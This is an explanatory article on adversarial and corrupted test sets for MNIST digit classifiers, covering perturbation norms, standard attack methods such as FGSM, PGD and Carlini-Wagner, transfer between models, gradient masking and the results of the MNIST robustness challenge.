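# Adversarial and deliberately hard test sets for MNIST digit classifiers

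## What is MNIST, and why test a digit classifier on altered digits?

MNIST is a collection of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits, each labelled from 0 to 9. Researchers use it to train and compare image classifiers, which are programs that assign each image one label from a fixed list. The name is short for "Modified NIST", after the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which supplied the handwriting. Three researchers assembled the collection in the early 1990s, and both beginners and specialists still test methods on it. An ordinary neural network mislabels at most about one MNIST digit in a hundred. Researchers have also built altered versions of the digits that people can read easily but on which the same networks can fail badly.

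### The images

NIST had two collections of handwritten digits, one by Census Bureau employees, intended for training, and one by high-school students, intended for testing. The employees' digits are much cleaner, so a classifier's score depended heavily on which collection it was trained on. LeCun, Cortes and Burges explain in *The MNIST Database* that they mixed the two for this reason. They took 30,000 images from each collection for a training set of 60,000, and 5,000 from each for a test set of 10,000, with no writer appearing in both sets.

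The NIST originals were pure black and white. LeCun and colleagues shrank each digit to fit a 20-by-20-pixel box, which left grey pixels along its edges, and then placed it in a 28-by-28-pixel frame with its centre of mass in the middle. An MNIST image is therefore a list of 784 numbers. The files store these as whole numbers from 0 (no ink) to 255 (full ink), and robustness researchers usually rescale them to between 0 and 1.

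Few of the 784 numbers lie in the middle of that range, so an MNIST digit is very nearly a black-and-white drawing. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), a paper on defending classifiers against deliberate attack, reports that over 80% of the pixels in an average MNIST image are exactly 0 or 1. Only 6%, or about 47 pixels, lie between 0.2 and 0.8.

The MNIST creators' description of how they built the dataset was too vague to reproduce exactly. In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) reconstructed the procedure by matching MNIST digits to their NIST originals. They also traced the test images to their writers and found that students wrote the first 5,001 and 48 Census employees wrote the remaining 4,999. The students' half is the harder one, although the creators wrote on their page that the first 5,000 images are the clean ones. A researcher who saves time by attacking only the first thousand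 test images is therefore using digits from the harder half.

### Accuracy on unaltered digits

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier labels correctly. On MNIST it is high for almost any method. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives about 90% for a linear model, which just adds up weighted pixels, and 95 to 98% for a small network with a few hundred hidden units. Convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image, exceed 99%. One of them, LeNet-5, had already reached 99.05% in 1998.

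This is partly because most digits are easy to tell apart. In *On Linear Separability of the MNIST Handwritten Digits Dataset*, Hajnal (2026) checked every pair of digits in the training set and found that for 38 of the 45 pairs, a single flat boundary in the space of 784 pixel values separates the two digits without error. The seven exceptions are pairs of similar-looking digits, such as 3 and 5 or 4 and 9.

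In *An Ensemble of Simple Convolutional Neural Network Models for MNIST Digit Recognition*, An, Lee and colleagues (2020) trained 30 networks of each of three designs, which averaged about 99.7% accuracy. With nine networks voting, they reached 99.91%, or nine errors in 10,000. Hajnal still names this as the best published result and compares it with an estimated human error rate of about 0.2%. The record slightly overstates the method's accuracy, because An and colleagues chose the nine networks by their scores on the test set. Randomly drawn groups of nine averaged 99.81%. The remaining differences between the best classifiers come down to a handful of images, so there is hardly anything left to measure on clean digits.

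### Why 99% says little about other images

A test score estimates how often a classifier will misread new digits from the same population of writers, scanned, shrunk and centred by the same procedure. For such digits, the MNIST score has held up well. MNIST's creators prepared 60,000 test digits but released only 10,000. Yadav and Bottou rebuilt the other 50,000 and tested a variant of LeNet-5 on both groups. Its error rate was 0.82% on the released digits and 1.08% on the rebuilt ones, with margins of error that just overlap. That is a small increase, given that hundreds of papers had reported results on the same 10,000 images over twenty-five years.

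The score doesn't guarantee accuracy outside those limits, even when the departure is small. Because of a rounding error, MNIST digits are on average half a pixel off centre. Yadav and Bottou report that training on correctly centred digits gives substantially worse results on the standard test set. Differences between NIST's two original collections had caused a similar problem on a larger scale. Classifiers that got under 1% of the Census employees' digits wrong got about 10% of the students' digits wrong.

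Average accuracy on test images can also hide failures on images nearly identical to them. A test set covers only a tiny fraction of the possible settings of 784 pixels, and a random draw will almost never include an image made by changing each pixel slightly in a carefully chosen direction. A classifier could score 99% and still misclassify a slightly altered version of every test image.

Brittleness means failure on images that people still read correctly. The definition depends on the human label, which is the digit that most human judges see in an image. This may differ from the label the image inherited from its original. If an alteration makes a 3 look like an 8 to people, a classifier that answers 8 is correct, even if the inherited label is still 3. The definition also excludes images that people can't recognise as any digit. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the First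 Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, found it straightforward to make such images that even a well-defended classifier labelled as a digit with high certainty. That is a fault, but it isn't brittleness because the images contain no digit to misread.

### Four kinds of test set

Researchers have gone beyond the standard test images in four ways, and a wrong answer means something different in each.

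In the most studied kind, an attacker computes a perturbation against a particular model. For a 7 that the model labels correctly, the attacker uses the model's internals to work out whether to lighten or darken each pixel, then applies small changes until the model no longer labels the image a 7. The result is an adversarial example, an input altered on purpose to make a classifier give a wrong answer. On MNIST, a typical limit on the change is 0.3 per pixel, which shows up as grey blotches over a digit that usually stays legible.

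A corruption, by contrast, is a change made without regard to any model, such as blur, noise or a shift. In *MNIST-C*, Mu and Gilmer (2019) applied 15 corruptions to the test set. The most harmful was shifting the digits, which lowered the accuracy of their baseline, a simple convolutional network, from 99.22% on clean digits to 56.33%. Shifted digits were unfamiliar to the network because MNIST's creators had centred every training image. Across the corruptions, most of the network's errors were on images that people would find easy.

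An attacker can also alter an image so that people see a different digit but the model's answer stays the same. Such an image is called an invariance example. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) demonstrates this on a toy model that first applies thresholding, which sets each pixel to black or white according to a cut-off. Suppose someone closes the open side of a 3 with grey strokes of brightness 0.45. A person now sees a smudgy 8, but a cut-off of 0.5 removes the new strokes, so the model still classifies the image as a 3. This error is the opposite of brittleness, because the model's answer stays the same when it should change.

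Finally, some test sets use new digits, which may be ambiguous, machine-generated or written by other people. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) describes an ambiguous set, Ambiguous-MNIST. Its makers used a network that compresses an image into a short code and can draw an image from a code. They blended the codes of two different digits and had the network draw the result. A blend of a 4 and a 9 may pass for either. Nobody wrote the image with a particular digit in mind, and its stored label comes from the probabilities of an existing MNIST classifier. A model that disagrees with the label is therefore not necessarily wrong, and judging its answer requires asking people what they see.

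### Measuring a change

To state how far an attacker has moved an image, researchers subtract the original from the altered version, pixel by pixel, and measure the resulting list of differences (δ₁, δ₂, …). They mostly use three measures, or norms:

- L0 is the number of pixels that changed, that is, the number of differences other than zero.
- L2 is the straight-line distance between the two images, √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …).
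- L-infinity is the largest change to any one pixel, the maximum of |δ₁|, |δ₂|, ….

A toy image has four pixels in a row, (0, 1, 1, 0), which form a bright bar on a dark background. An attacker raises the first pixel to 0.3 and lowers the third to 0.6. The change is (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0). It affects two pixels, so its L0 size is 2. Its L2 size is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5, and its L-infinity size is 0.4. The table compares this change with three others.

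| Change to (0, 1, 1, 0) | Altered image | L0 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two pixels, by 0.3 and 0.4 | (0.3, 1, 0.6, 0) | 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| One pixel, by 0.5 | (0.5, 1, 1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All four pixels, by 0.25 | (0.25, 0.75, 0.75, 0.25) | 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Whole bar one pixel to the right | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 2 | 1.41 | 1 |

Three of these changes have the same L2 size but quite different sizes in the other norms. A classifier can therefore withstand changes that are small in one norm and fail on changes that are small in another. There is also no fixed conversion between norms. On a full MNIST image, changing every pixel by 0.3 gives an L-infinity size of 0.3 and an L2 size of 0.3 × √784 = 8.4.

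Norms are a poor measure of how different two images look to a person, as the shifted bar shows. A person sees the same bar in a slightly different place, but in L2 and L-infinity this is the largest change in the table. None of the corruptions in MNIST-C is limited to a small distance in any of these norms, so a defence tuned to one norm may not help against them.

### The vocabulary of attacks

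The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), is the largest change an attacker may make to an image, measured in a stated norm. With an L-infinity budget of 0.3, the attacker may change all 784 pixels, but can raise a background pixel only from 0 to 0.3 and lower a full-ink pixel only from 1 to 0.7.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly after the strongest attack tried within the budget. According to Schott and colleagues, the most successful defence in 2018 had a robust accuracy of 88.79% at that same budget of 0.3. A published robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true one, because a better attack could only lower it. Certified accuracy is a lower bound. It is the share of test images that the model labels correctly and for which someone has proved that no change within the budget alters the label.

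Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker can use the target model's weights, which are the numbers adjusted during training, and its gradients, which indicate how a slight change in each pixel affects the model's output. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* also gives its white-box attacker the training data and procedure. In a transfer attack, the attacker cannot see the target's weights, so they train a substitute model, compute adversarial examples on it, and try them on the target. This attacker is in a weaker position, but because transfer attacks don't use the target's gradients, they are a useful check on gradient masking, in which a model's gradients mislead attacks and make the model look robust when it is not.

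Adversarial training defends a model against attack by training it on adversarial examples. The trainer repeatedly computes new examples against the model's current version and trains it to give each one its original label.

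## How is an adversarial digit computed?

Training a network means changing its weights to lower its loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image's pixels instead. Most attacks calculate the gradient of the loss as training does, but with respect to the pixels, and they differ mainly in how they limit the change and how thoroughly they search.

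### The first method, and the two halves of MNIST

The term "adversarial example" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took an image x and a wrong label l, and looked for the smallest change r that would make a classifier f answer l:

minimise ‖r‖₂, subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1.

Nobody knows how to solve this exactly for a neural network in general. Szegedy and colleagues therefore swapped the strict requirement for a penalty:

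minimise c·|r| + loss(x + r, l), with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1.

The loss is low when the network outputs l, and the constant c sets how heavily distorting the image is penalised. They solved this with L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method that uses gradients, and searched over c for the smallest change that still produced the wrong label.

The method worked on every MNIST digit and every network tested, though none of the networks were convolutional. One network with two hidden layers of 100 units each misclassified 1.64% of the clean test digits. Adversarial changes with a root mean square of 0.058 per pixel (an L2 size of about 1.6) reduced its accuracy on the training digits to zero. With random noise five times that size, it misclassified only 5% of the training digits.

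To test whether such failures were accidents of one training run or one set of training images, Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 training images into two halves and trained a network with the same layout on each. They then computed altered test digits against the first network and tested the second on them. At the minimum distortion, the second network misclassified 5.9% of these digits, compared with 2.4% of digits with random noise of similar size. When they enlarged each change from about 0.06 to 0.1 per pixel without altering its direction, the second network misclassified 43%, while random noise of that size still caused errors on under 3%. With the networks' roles swapped, the first network misclassified 27%.

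So the quirks of one training set can't be the whole cause. Minimal adversarial examples transferred weakly, though, because each sits just past the point where the network it was computed for changes its answer, and that point is slightly different for another network.

### How small changes add up

A linear classifier shows why a faint change to every pixel can matter so much. Suppose a model tells 3s from 7s with a weighted sum of the 784 pixels,

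s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₇₈₄x₇₈₄ + b,

and answers 3 when s is positive. The weights have an average absolute value of 0.05, and the attacker may change each pixel by up to ε = 0.1. To push a 3 towards 7, the attacker lowers every pixel with a positive weight by 0.1 and raises every pixel with a negative weight by 0.1. Each of these moves reduces the score, and together they reduce it by

0.1 × 0.05 × 784 = 3.92.

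Changing one pixel of average weight by 0.1 moves the score by only 0.005. Changing every pixel by 0.1 in a random direction also has little effect, because the changes mostly cancel. If every weight had size 0.05, random changes would typically move the score by 0.1 × 0.05 × √784 = 0.14, which is 1/28 of what the attacker achieves with changes of the same size.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the general formula for the change in the score as ε·m·n, where n is the number of pixels and m is their mean absolute weight. The L-infinity size of the change to the image stays at ε regardless of the number of pixels, but its effect on the score grows as pixels are added.

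The figure of 3.92 assumes that every pixel can change fully in either direction, but most MNIST pixels can't. Valid pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so the attacker must clip any change that would take a background pixel below 0 or a full-ink pixel above 1. Suppose every pixel is exactly 0 or 1 and half of the attacker's changes point out of range. Clipping then halves the drop in score to 1.96. A 3 with a score of 2 would have dropped to −1.92 and been classified as a 7, but with clipping its score is 0.04 and the model still classifies it as a 3. If a fifth of the pixels could change fully in either direction and the rest were still at 0 or 1, the drop would be 2.35.

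Clipping weakens the attack less when the weights resemble the digit, with positive weights where the ink is and negative weights around it. The attacker then fades the ink and adds grey to the background, and both changes stay in range. The attack still works on a real linear model. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one on 3s and 7s that had a 1.6% error rate on clean digits, and a change of 0.25 per pixel raised this to 99%.

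### One step: the fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues turned this reasoning into an attack on neural networks, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). A network has no single weight per pixel, but the gradient of its loss gives a local substitute, a list of 784 slopes. The attacker computes this list once, keeps only the signs, and moves every pixel by the full budget:

x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)).

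Here J is the loss, θ the network's weights and y the correct label. If we ignore clipping, this is the most damaging change the budget allows for the linear model that separates 3s from 7s. For a network it is an approximation that treats the loss as linear near the digit.

With ε = 0.25, FGSM raised the error of a ten-digit linear classifier to 99.9%. A maxout network, in which each unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums, misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. Goodfellow and colleagues defended this large ε on the grounds that MNIST pixels essentially record ink or no ink, so a classifier should tolerate grey smudges that people can easily read through.

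Two sets of FGSM digits with the same ε can differ if only one set was clipped. Clipping is optional in the CleverHans attack library, according to its *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016). Without clipping, a background pixel can end up at −0.25, a value that no MNIST file contains.

### Many steps: projected gradient descent

The slopes at the original digit may be a poor guide 0.3 away from it. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test of a classifier in the L-infinity norm. The attacker proceeds as follows:

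1. Start from a random image within the budget, by adding to each pixel a random amount between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image and move every pixel by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Project the result back into the budget: any pixel more than ε from its original value returns to the nearest allowed value. Clip every pixel to the range 0 to 1.
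4. Repeat the second and third steps a set number of times.

In symbols, with Π for the projection and L for the loss,

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α·sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y))).

On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 with ε = 0.3. A pixel whose original value is 0.2 may then range from 0 to 0.5. If it starts at 0.35 and its gradient stays positive, it reaches 0.5 after 15 steps and projection holds it there. If changes to other pixels later reverse the sign of its gradient, its value can fall again, which cannot happen in FGSM. Forty steps can move a pixel by up to 0.4, enough to cross the 0.3 range open to any pixel that began at 0 or 1.

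The random start lets an attacker run PGD several times on one digit and keep the result that is worst for the classifier. Mądry and colleagues tested how much the starting point matters by running the attack from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images. The runs ended at widely separated images, but their final losses were similar, with no outliers. They conjectured from these experiments that no other attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD, though they acknowledged that isolated points with higher loss could exist.

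### The smallest change: the Carlini-Wagner attack

FGSM and PGD fix the budget and look for the highest loss within it. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, returned to the earlier problem of finding the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label t. Their L2 attack solves

minimise ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c·f(x′), where x′ = ½(tanh(w) + 1).

The attacker adjusts w, a list of 784 unrestricted numbers. Because tanh always lies between −1 and 1, every pixel of x′ lies between 0 and 1 and the attacker never has to clip them. Clipping disrupts optimisers that build up momentum over several steps.

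The function f measures how far the network is from answering t:

f(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ ).

Z denotes the network's ten logits, the raw scores that its last step turns into probabilities. With κ = 0, f is positive while any other digit has a higher logit than t, and zero otherwise. A larger κ makes the attacker continue until t's logit exceeds all the others by at least κ, which yields a more confident error and a larger change to the image.

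Carlini and Wagner chose this f after comparing seven candidates on MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The best and worst differed in quality by a factor of three. The usual training loss was one of the poor choices. The network is so confident near an ordinary digit that this loss barely changes with the pixels, so c has to be enormous for the search to change the image at all. Once the image has changed, the gradient grows about half a million times larger, and the same c makes the search overshoot closer solutions.

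The attacker finds c by binary search. On MNIST, values below 0.1 rarely produced an adversarial example, and values above 1 always did but with more distortion than necessary. Carlini and Wagner used 20 rounds of search with 10,000 gradient steps in each. They then rounded each pixel to one of the 256 brightness levels that an image file can store. Rounding can erase changes this small, and when it did, they repaired the image one pixel at a time.

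Carlini and Wagner adapted their L2 attack to the L0 and L-infinity norms, where ordinary gradient descent works badly. For L0, the attacker runs the L2 attack, restores and freezes the pixel whose change contributes least to the misclassification, and repeats both steps until the attack fails. For L-infinity, the attacker penalises every pixel change above a threshold, lowers the threshold by a tenth each time all the changes fit under it, and stops when they no longer fit.

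### Changing only a few pixels

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, had approached the L0 problem from the other end, beginning with no altered pixels and adding them. Their attack ranks pixels with a saliency map, which scores each pixel i by how much more ink there would help the target digit t and hurt the rest. With Fⱼ for the network's output for digit j, the score is

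S(x, t)[i] = (∂Fₜ/∂xᵢ) · |Σⱼ≠ₜ ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ|

if the first factor is positive and the sum inside the bars is negative, and 0 otherwise.

Few single pixels meet both conditions, so Papernot and colleagues scored pixels in pairs. In their example, one pixel has slopes of 5 for the target and 0.1 for the other digits combined. It fails because its slope for the other digits is slightly positive. A second pixel, with slopes of −0.5 and −6, fails because its slope for the target is negative. The two pixels' slopes sum to 4.5 and −5.9, so the pair meets both conditions. The attacker sets the best pair to full ink, recomputes the map, and repeats until the network classifies the image as t or the number of altered pixels reaches a limit.

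Papernot and colleagues ran this attack on a network based on LeNet, changing at most 112 pixels per digit. They took 10,000 digits from each of three sets (training, validation and test) and, for each digit, targeted all nine wrong labels. The attack succeeded in 97.10% of the 270,000 attempts, and successful attempts changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, about 32 of 784. Erasing ink succeeded in only 64.7% of attempts.

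A pixel that goes from 0 to 1 is easy to see, so they also asked people to read the digits. Online participants correctly labelled 95.3% of unaltered digits, about 90% of digits with up to 112 altered pixels, and 71% of digits with more. The altered digits are therefore mostly legible, though somewhat harder to read than the originals, and people may also misread a small share of the 97.10%.

All the methods so far need gradients, so gradient masking can defeat them. Mądry and colleagues suspected gradient masking in their own defended network, where PGD limited in L2 missed adversarial examples that an attack without gradients found. The pointwise attack, which Schott and colleagues introduced in 2018, needs only the model's predictions. The attacker adds salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels fully black or white, until the model misclassifies the digit. The attacker then restores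 the altered pixels one at a time, keeping each restoration if the model is still wrong, and repeats the process until restoring any remaining altered pixel would make the prediction correct again.

This attack may miss the smallest set of pixel changes that fools the model. Suppose the noise alters 60 pixels and restoration reduces that number to 12. Restoring any one of the 12 would undo the misclassification, but a different set of 12, or even 6, might also have fooled the model. Running the attack again from another random start may find a smaller set.

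### From an attack to a test set

To turn any of these attacks into a test set, a researcher runs it against a chosen source model on each of the 10,000 MNIST test images and saves the altered images with their original labels. Anyone can then measure another classifier's accuracy on the saved file exactly as on clean MNIST. An attack that targets each of the nine wrong labels in turn produces 90,000 images, as it did for Papernot and colleagues.

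The attack's name is a poor guide to how hard the resulting file is, because difficulty also depends on other choices, such as which wrong digit the attacker targets. Carlini and Wagner compared attacks on a convolutional network with 99.5% clean accuracy, using the first 1,000 test images. The table gives the average change each attack needed when the target was the easiest wrong digit for each image, a random one or the hardest one.

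| Attack | Norm | Easiest wrong digit | Random wrong digit | Hardest wrong digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map, better of two variants | L0 | 17 pixels | 45 pixels | 100 pixels |
| Carlini-Wagner | L0 | 8.5 pixels | 16 pixels | 33 pixels |
| Carlini-Wagner | L2 | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 |
| FGSM | L-infinity | 0.22 | 0.26 (42% succeeded) | none succeeded |
| FGSM in many small steps | L-infinity | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
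| Carlini-Wagner | L-infinity | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.23 |

An untargeted attack accepts any wrong answer and corresponds roughly to the column for the easiest digit. A targeted attack must produce a particular digit, which needs a larger perturbation. On this network, a budget of 0.2 would be enough for the easiest wrong digit on average, but not for the hardest. Papernot and colleagues found it hard to get other digits classified as 1 or 7 and easy to get them classified as 0, 8 or 9. A targeted test set with random targets therefore mixes easy and hard tasks.

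Mądry and colleagues point out that a budget above 0.5 per pixel is too large to be useful, because an attacker could turn any digit into a uniform grey square that no classifier or person could label. Even with a budget of 0.3, a single FGSM step cut the accuracy of their ordinary network from 99.2% on clean digits to 6.4%.

Steps and restarts matter most when the source model is hard to fool. The adversarially trained network that Mądry and colleagues put online as a public challenge still labelled 93.2% of digits correctly after one run of 40 PGD steps, and 89.3% after 20 runs of 100 steps. Saving images from the single run would have produced a noticeably easier test set at the same stated perturbation budget. Schott and colleagues ran many different attacks on each digit and kept the smallest successful change, which is slower but depends less on the weaknesses of any one method.

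The source model matters because a saved file of adversarial digits is a transfer attack on every model other than the one used to compute it. Szegedy and colleagues compared two networks with two hidden layers each, one with 100 units per layer and one with 200. Digits altered to fool the larger network caused 20.3% errors on the smaller one, compared with 6.6% in the other direction. Part of the difference may be because the changes made against the larger network were slightly bigger, at 0.065 per pixel compared with 0.058.

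Methods that minimise the change are also a poor choice for a saved file, because they produce digits that barely fool the source model. An attacker who wants the errors to carry over to other models can enlarge the change, as Szegedy and colleagues did, or raise κ in the Carlini-Wagner attack. Minimum changes are more useful for measuring the source model. If a researcher records the smallest successful change for every digit, a single run is enough to estimate robust accuracy at any budget ε as the share of digits that needed a larger change.

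### Why do small changes work?

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial images lie in tiny pockets, each so improbable that ordinary test images never fall into one, even though there is one near almost every digit. They compared the pockets to the rational numbers, which are found arbitrarily close to any real number. They presented this as a possible explanation and said they did not know how common adversarial images were.

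Goodfellow and colleagues disagreed that the wrong answers come in isolated pockets. A single step along a gradient would usually miss such pockets, but FGSM finds wrong answers in one step. They also moved a digit 4 steadily along the FGSM direction and plotted the network's ten scores. The scores followed nearly straight lines, and the wrong answers persisted over a wide range of ε. They concluded that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Designers use nearly linear units because these are easier to train, and small pixel changes add up in the resulting networks as they do in the weighted sum for 3s and 7s.

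Several of their other experiments support this view. An average of twelve networks still misread 91.1% of digits altered to fool it, so the fault is not specific to single models. Linearity would also explain why different models make the same mistakes. When a maxout network and a plain linear classifier both misread an altered digit, the linear classifier gave the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. A radial basis function network, which is strongly non-linear and responds strongly only to images close to a stored pattern, gave the same wrong label as the maxout network in just 54.3% of such cases. It still misread 55.4% of FGSM digits, but its average confidence in its wrong answers was 1.2%.

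Carlini and Wagner later found something similar with a stronger attack. As they moved in a straight line from a clean image to its adversarial version, the target class's logit rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9 across 1,000 MNIST digits and 1,000 CIFAR-10 images.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption more strictly. Many common networks divide the space of images into regions and are exactly linear within each one. If the linear explanation held exactly, an image and its FGSM version would lie in the same region. They did not, and the path between them was more non-linear than a path in a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the explanation's basic assumption. The result is evidence against exact linearity, but it is compatible with Carlini and Wagner's finding, because a score can rise steadily even if its slope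 changes slightly many times. The weaker claim that the scores change in a roughly constant direction over the distance an attacker needs still holds on MNIST.

Mądry and colleagues focus on the position of the decision boundary, the surface where the model's answer changes. In their illustration, a straight line separates two groups of points without error. A square around each point shows how far an attacker can move it. The line cuts through some of the squares, so an attacker can move those points across it. Ordinary training only requires the points themselves to be on the correct side, but a boundary that avoids all the squares has to bend around them.

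Distances measured on MNIST and training experiments both fit this explanation. The average Carlini-Wagner change is 1.36 in L2, smaller than the 1.41 produced by switching two pixels from black to white. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small convolutional networks on PGD examples, the networks gave the same answer to every image, although they could learn clean digits well. Larger networks learned both clean digits and PGD examples, as one would expect if the bent boundary is harder to represent.

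These two accounts are compatible. A nearly linear score explains how hundreds of faint changes can move a digit across a boundary, and ordinary training does not require that boundary to be far from the digit. The linear account weakens as the budget grows. Mądry and colleagues found that FGSM and PGD often reach similar images when ε is small, but that with larger budgets the successful changes align less with the gradient at the original digit. Some pointed partly against it, which a single FGSM step would never do.

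## How far can a saved adversarial test set be trusted?

A saved set of adversarial digits can prove that a classifier is fragile, but not that it is robust. Each image comes from a search for a weakness in one particular network, the source model. If another classifier misreads the image while people still see the original digit, that classifier has an error within the perturbation budget. If it reads the image correctly, another change of the same size might still fool it, because the saved change was designed for the source model. Accuracy on the saved set is therefore an upper bound on the classifier's robust accuracy, which is often much lower.

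The bound becomes tighter when a tester combines several attacks image by image. Suppose a classifier reads ten clean images correctly. One attack makes it misread the first three, and another makes it misread the third, fourth and fifth. Each attack alone leaves an accuracy of 70%. But an attacker needs only one success per image, and at least one attack works on five of the ten, so robust accuracy is at most 50%. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give a common definition of robustness that follows the same rule:

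average over test images (x, y) of [ max L(f(x′), y) over all x′ within ε of x ].

The tester finds the worst change to each image, then averages the results over all the images. Someone with several saved adversarial versions of the same test set can do the same by counting a digit as misread if the classifier gets any version of it wrong.

A single file can also rank two models wrongly, because a model usually does badly on images computed against it. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* gives an example from ImageNet, a collection of colour photographs in 1,000 classes. On images computed in one step against a network called Inception v4, the error rates were 60.2% for v4 and 43.8% for the older Inception v3. On images computed against v3, the order reversed, with error rates of 39.2% for v4 and 69.6% for v3.

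### The MNIST challenge

A public contest run by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) shows how loose the bound can be on digits. They adversarially trained a convolutional network and invited other researchers to fool it. Each entry was an altered copy of the MNIST test set, saved as a 10,000 × 784 array, with no pixel more than 0.3 from its original value. A script checked these limits and measured the network's accuracy on the entry.

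At first the organisers published the training code and the network's design but kept its weights secret, so every entry was a transfer attack. They released the weights in October 2017 and opened a second leaderboard for white-box attacks the next month. The table shows selected entries from both leaderboards. The errors include any digits the network would have misread without an attack.

| Attack | Computed on | Accuracy left | Errors |
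|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Public adversarially trained network | 97.79% | 221 |
| PGD | Public ordinary network | 96.81% | 319 |
| PGD | Three adversarially trained copies | 93.54% | 646 |
| AdvGAN (best transfer entry) | Entrant's own models | 92.76% | 724 |
| FGSM | The network itself | 96.36% | 364 |
| PGD, 100 steps | The network itself | 92.52% | 748 |
| PGD, 100 steps, 50 restarts | The network itself | 89.62% | 1,038 |
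| Guided Local Attack (best entry, August 2021) | The network itself | 88.00% | 1,200 |

White-box attacks eventually caused 1,200 errors, so the best transfer file, from AdvGAN, had missed at least 476 digits on which the network was vulnerable. But access to the weights didn't guarantee a good test. FGSM caused only half as many errors as AdvGAN, and a single run of 100-step PGD caused barely more than AdvGAN. A tester who stopped there might have thought the transfer file almost as good as a direct attack, but running PGD with 50 random restarts found another 290 errors.

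After that, progress was slow. This network's score was 88.79% after an entry from August 2018, which matches the figure given earlier for the strongest defence of that year. Three more years of submissions found only 79 further errors. This suggests, but does not prove, that the network's true robust accuracy at this budget is not far below 88%. The organisers stopped accepting entries in May 2022.

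The choice of source model made a large difference among the transfer entries. PGD images computed on three networks together caused about three times as many errors as images computed on the public adversarially trained network alone, probably because a change that fools three networks depends less on the quirks of any one. A stronger attack did not always produce a harder saved test set. FGSM is weaker than PGD, but its images computed on the public network were slightly more damaging, reducing accuracy to 97.66% compared with 97.79% for PGD. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* cites earlier findings that multi-step attacks transfer less well than single-step ones.

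The contest tested ever better attacks on the same network, so the bound could only get tighter. A published test set doesn't change as designers build new classifiers, and a good score becomes weaker evidence of robustness the more a classifier differs from the source model. Even the file that reduced the contest network's accuracy to 88.00% is only a transfer attack when used against a new network.

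### Gradient masking

Some saved files are weak because the source model's gradients were a poor indication of which changes would raise its loss. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* explains how training on one-step attacks such as FGSM can cause this. The network may become robust, so that no change within the budget raises its loss much. Or its loss may curve so sharply near each image that following the gradient for a single step produces a harmless image. Both outcomes lower the training loss, because the only adversarial images used in training are those the one-step attack produces.

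The paper found the second outcome in ImageNet networks and reports similar results on MNIST. An Inception v3 network trained in this way misclassified 26.6% of images from a direct one-step attack, but 36.3% of images transferred from an undefended Inception v4. The direct attacker knows more and should cause at least as many errors, so the direct attack must have missed some. Images computed on the masked network were also easier for other networks, with an error rate of 31.1% on Inception v4, compared with 39.2% for images computed on an ordinary Inception v3. A researcher who saved a test set from the masked network would unknowingly have an easier one.

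Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, list warning signs of masking, including transfer attacks that beat white-box attacks, a one-step attack that beats a multi-step one, and an attack that still fails on some images when its budget is unlimited. They examined nine defences presented at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on unusable gradients. They broke six of these completely and one partly.

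They concluded that the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, which they tested on CIFAR-10, did not rely on masking. The challenge results on MNIST suggest the same for L-infinity changes, since PGD did better than FGSM and the best white-box attack did better than the best transfer attack.

A designer can also raise a classifier's score on a saved test set without making the classifier much more robust, for example by cleaning up each image before classifying it. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) warns against testing such a defence with images computed on the undefended network, because the defended and undefended networks may have different weaknesses. PixelDefend, which cleans up images this way, had a reported accuracy of 75% on attacked CIFAR-10 images, but stronger attacks reduced it to under 10%.

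Carlini and colleagues want testers to design attacks for the particular defence being tested, and they consider tests without such attacks to be "of very limited utility". A test set saved before a defence existed can't include attacks designed for it. Schott and colleagues tested their own MNIST model with a range of standard attacks and added one that exploited the model's structure.

### Testing retrained networks on old attacks

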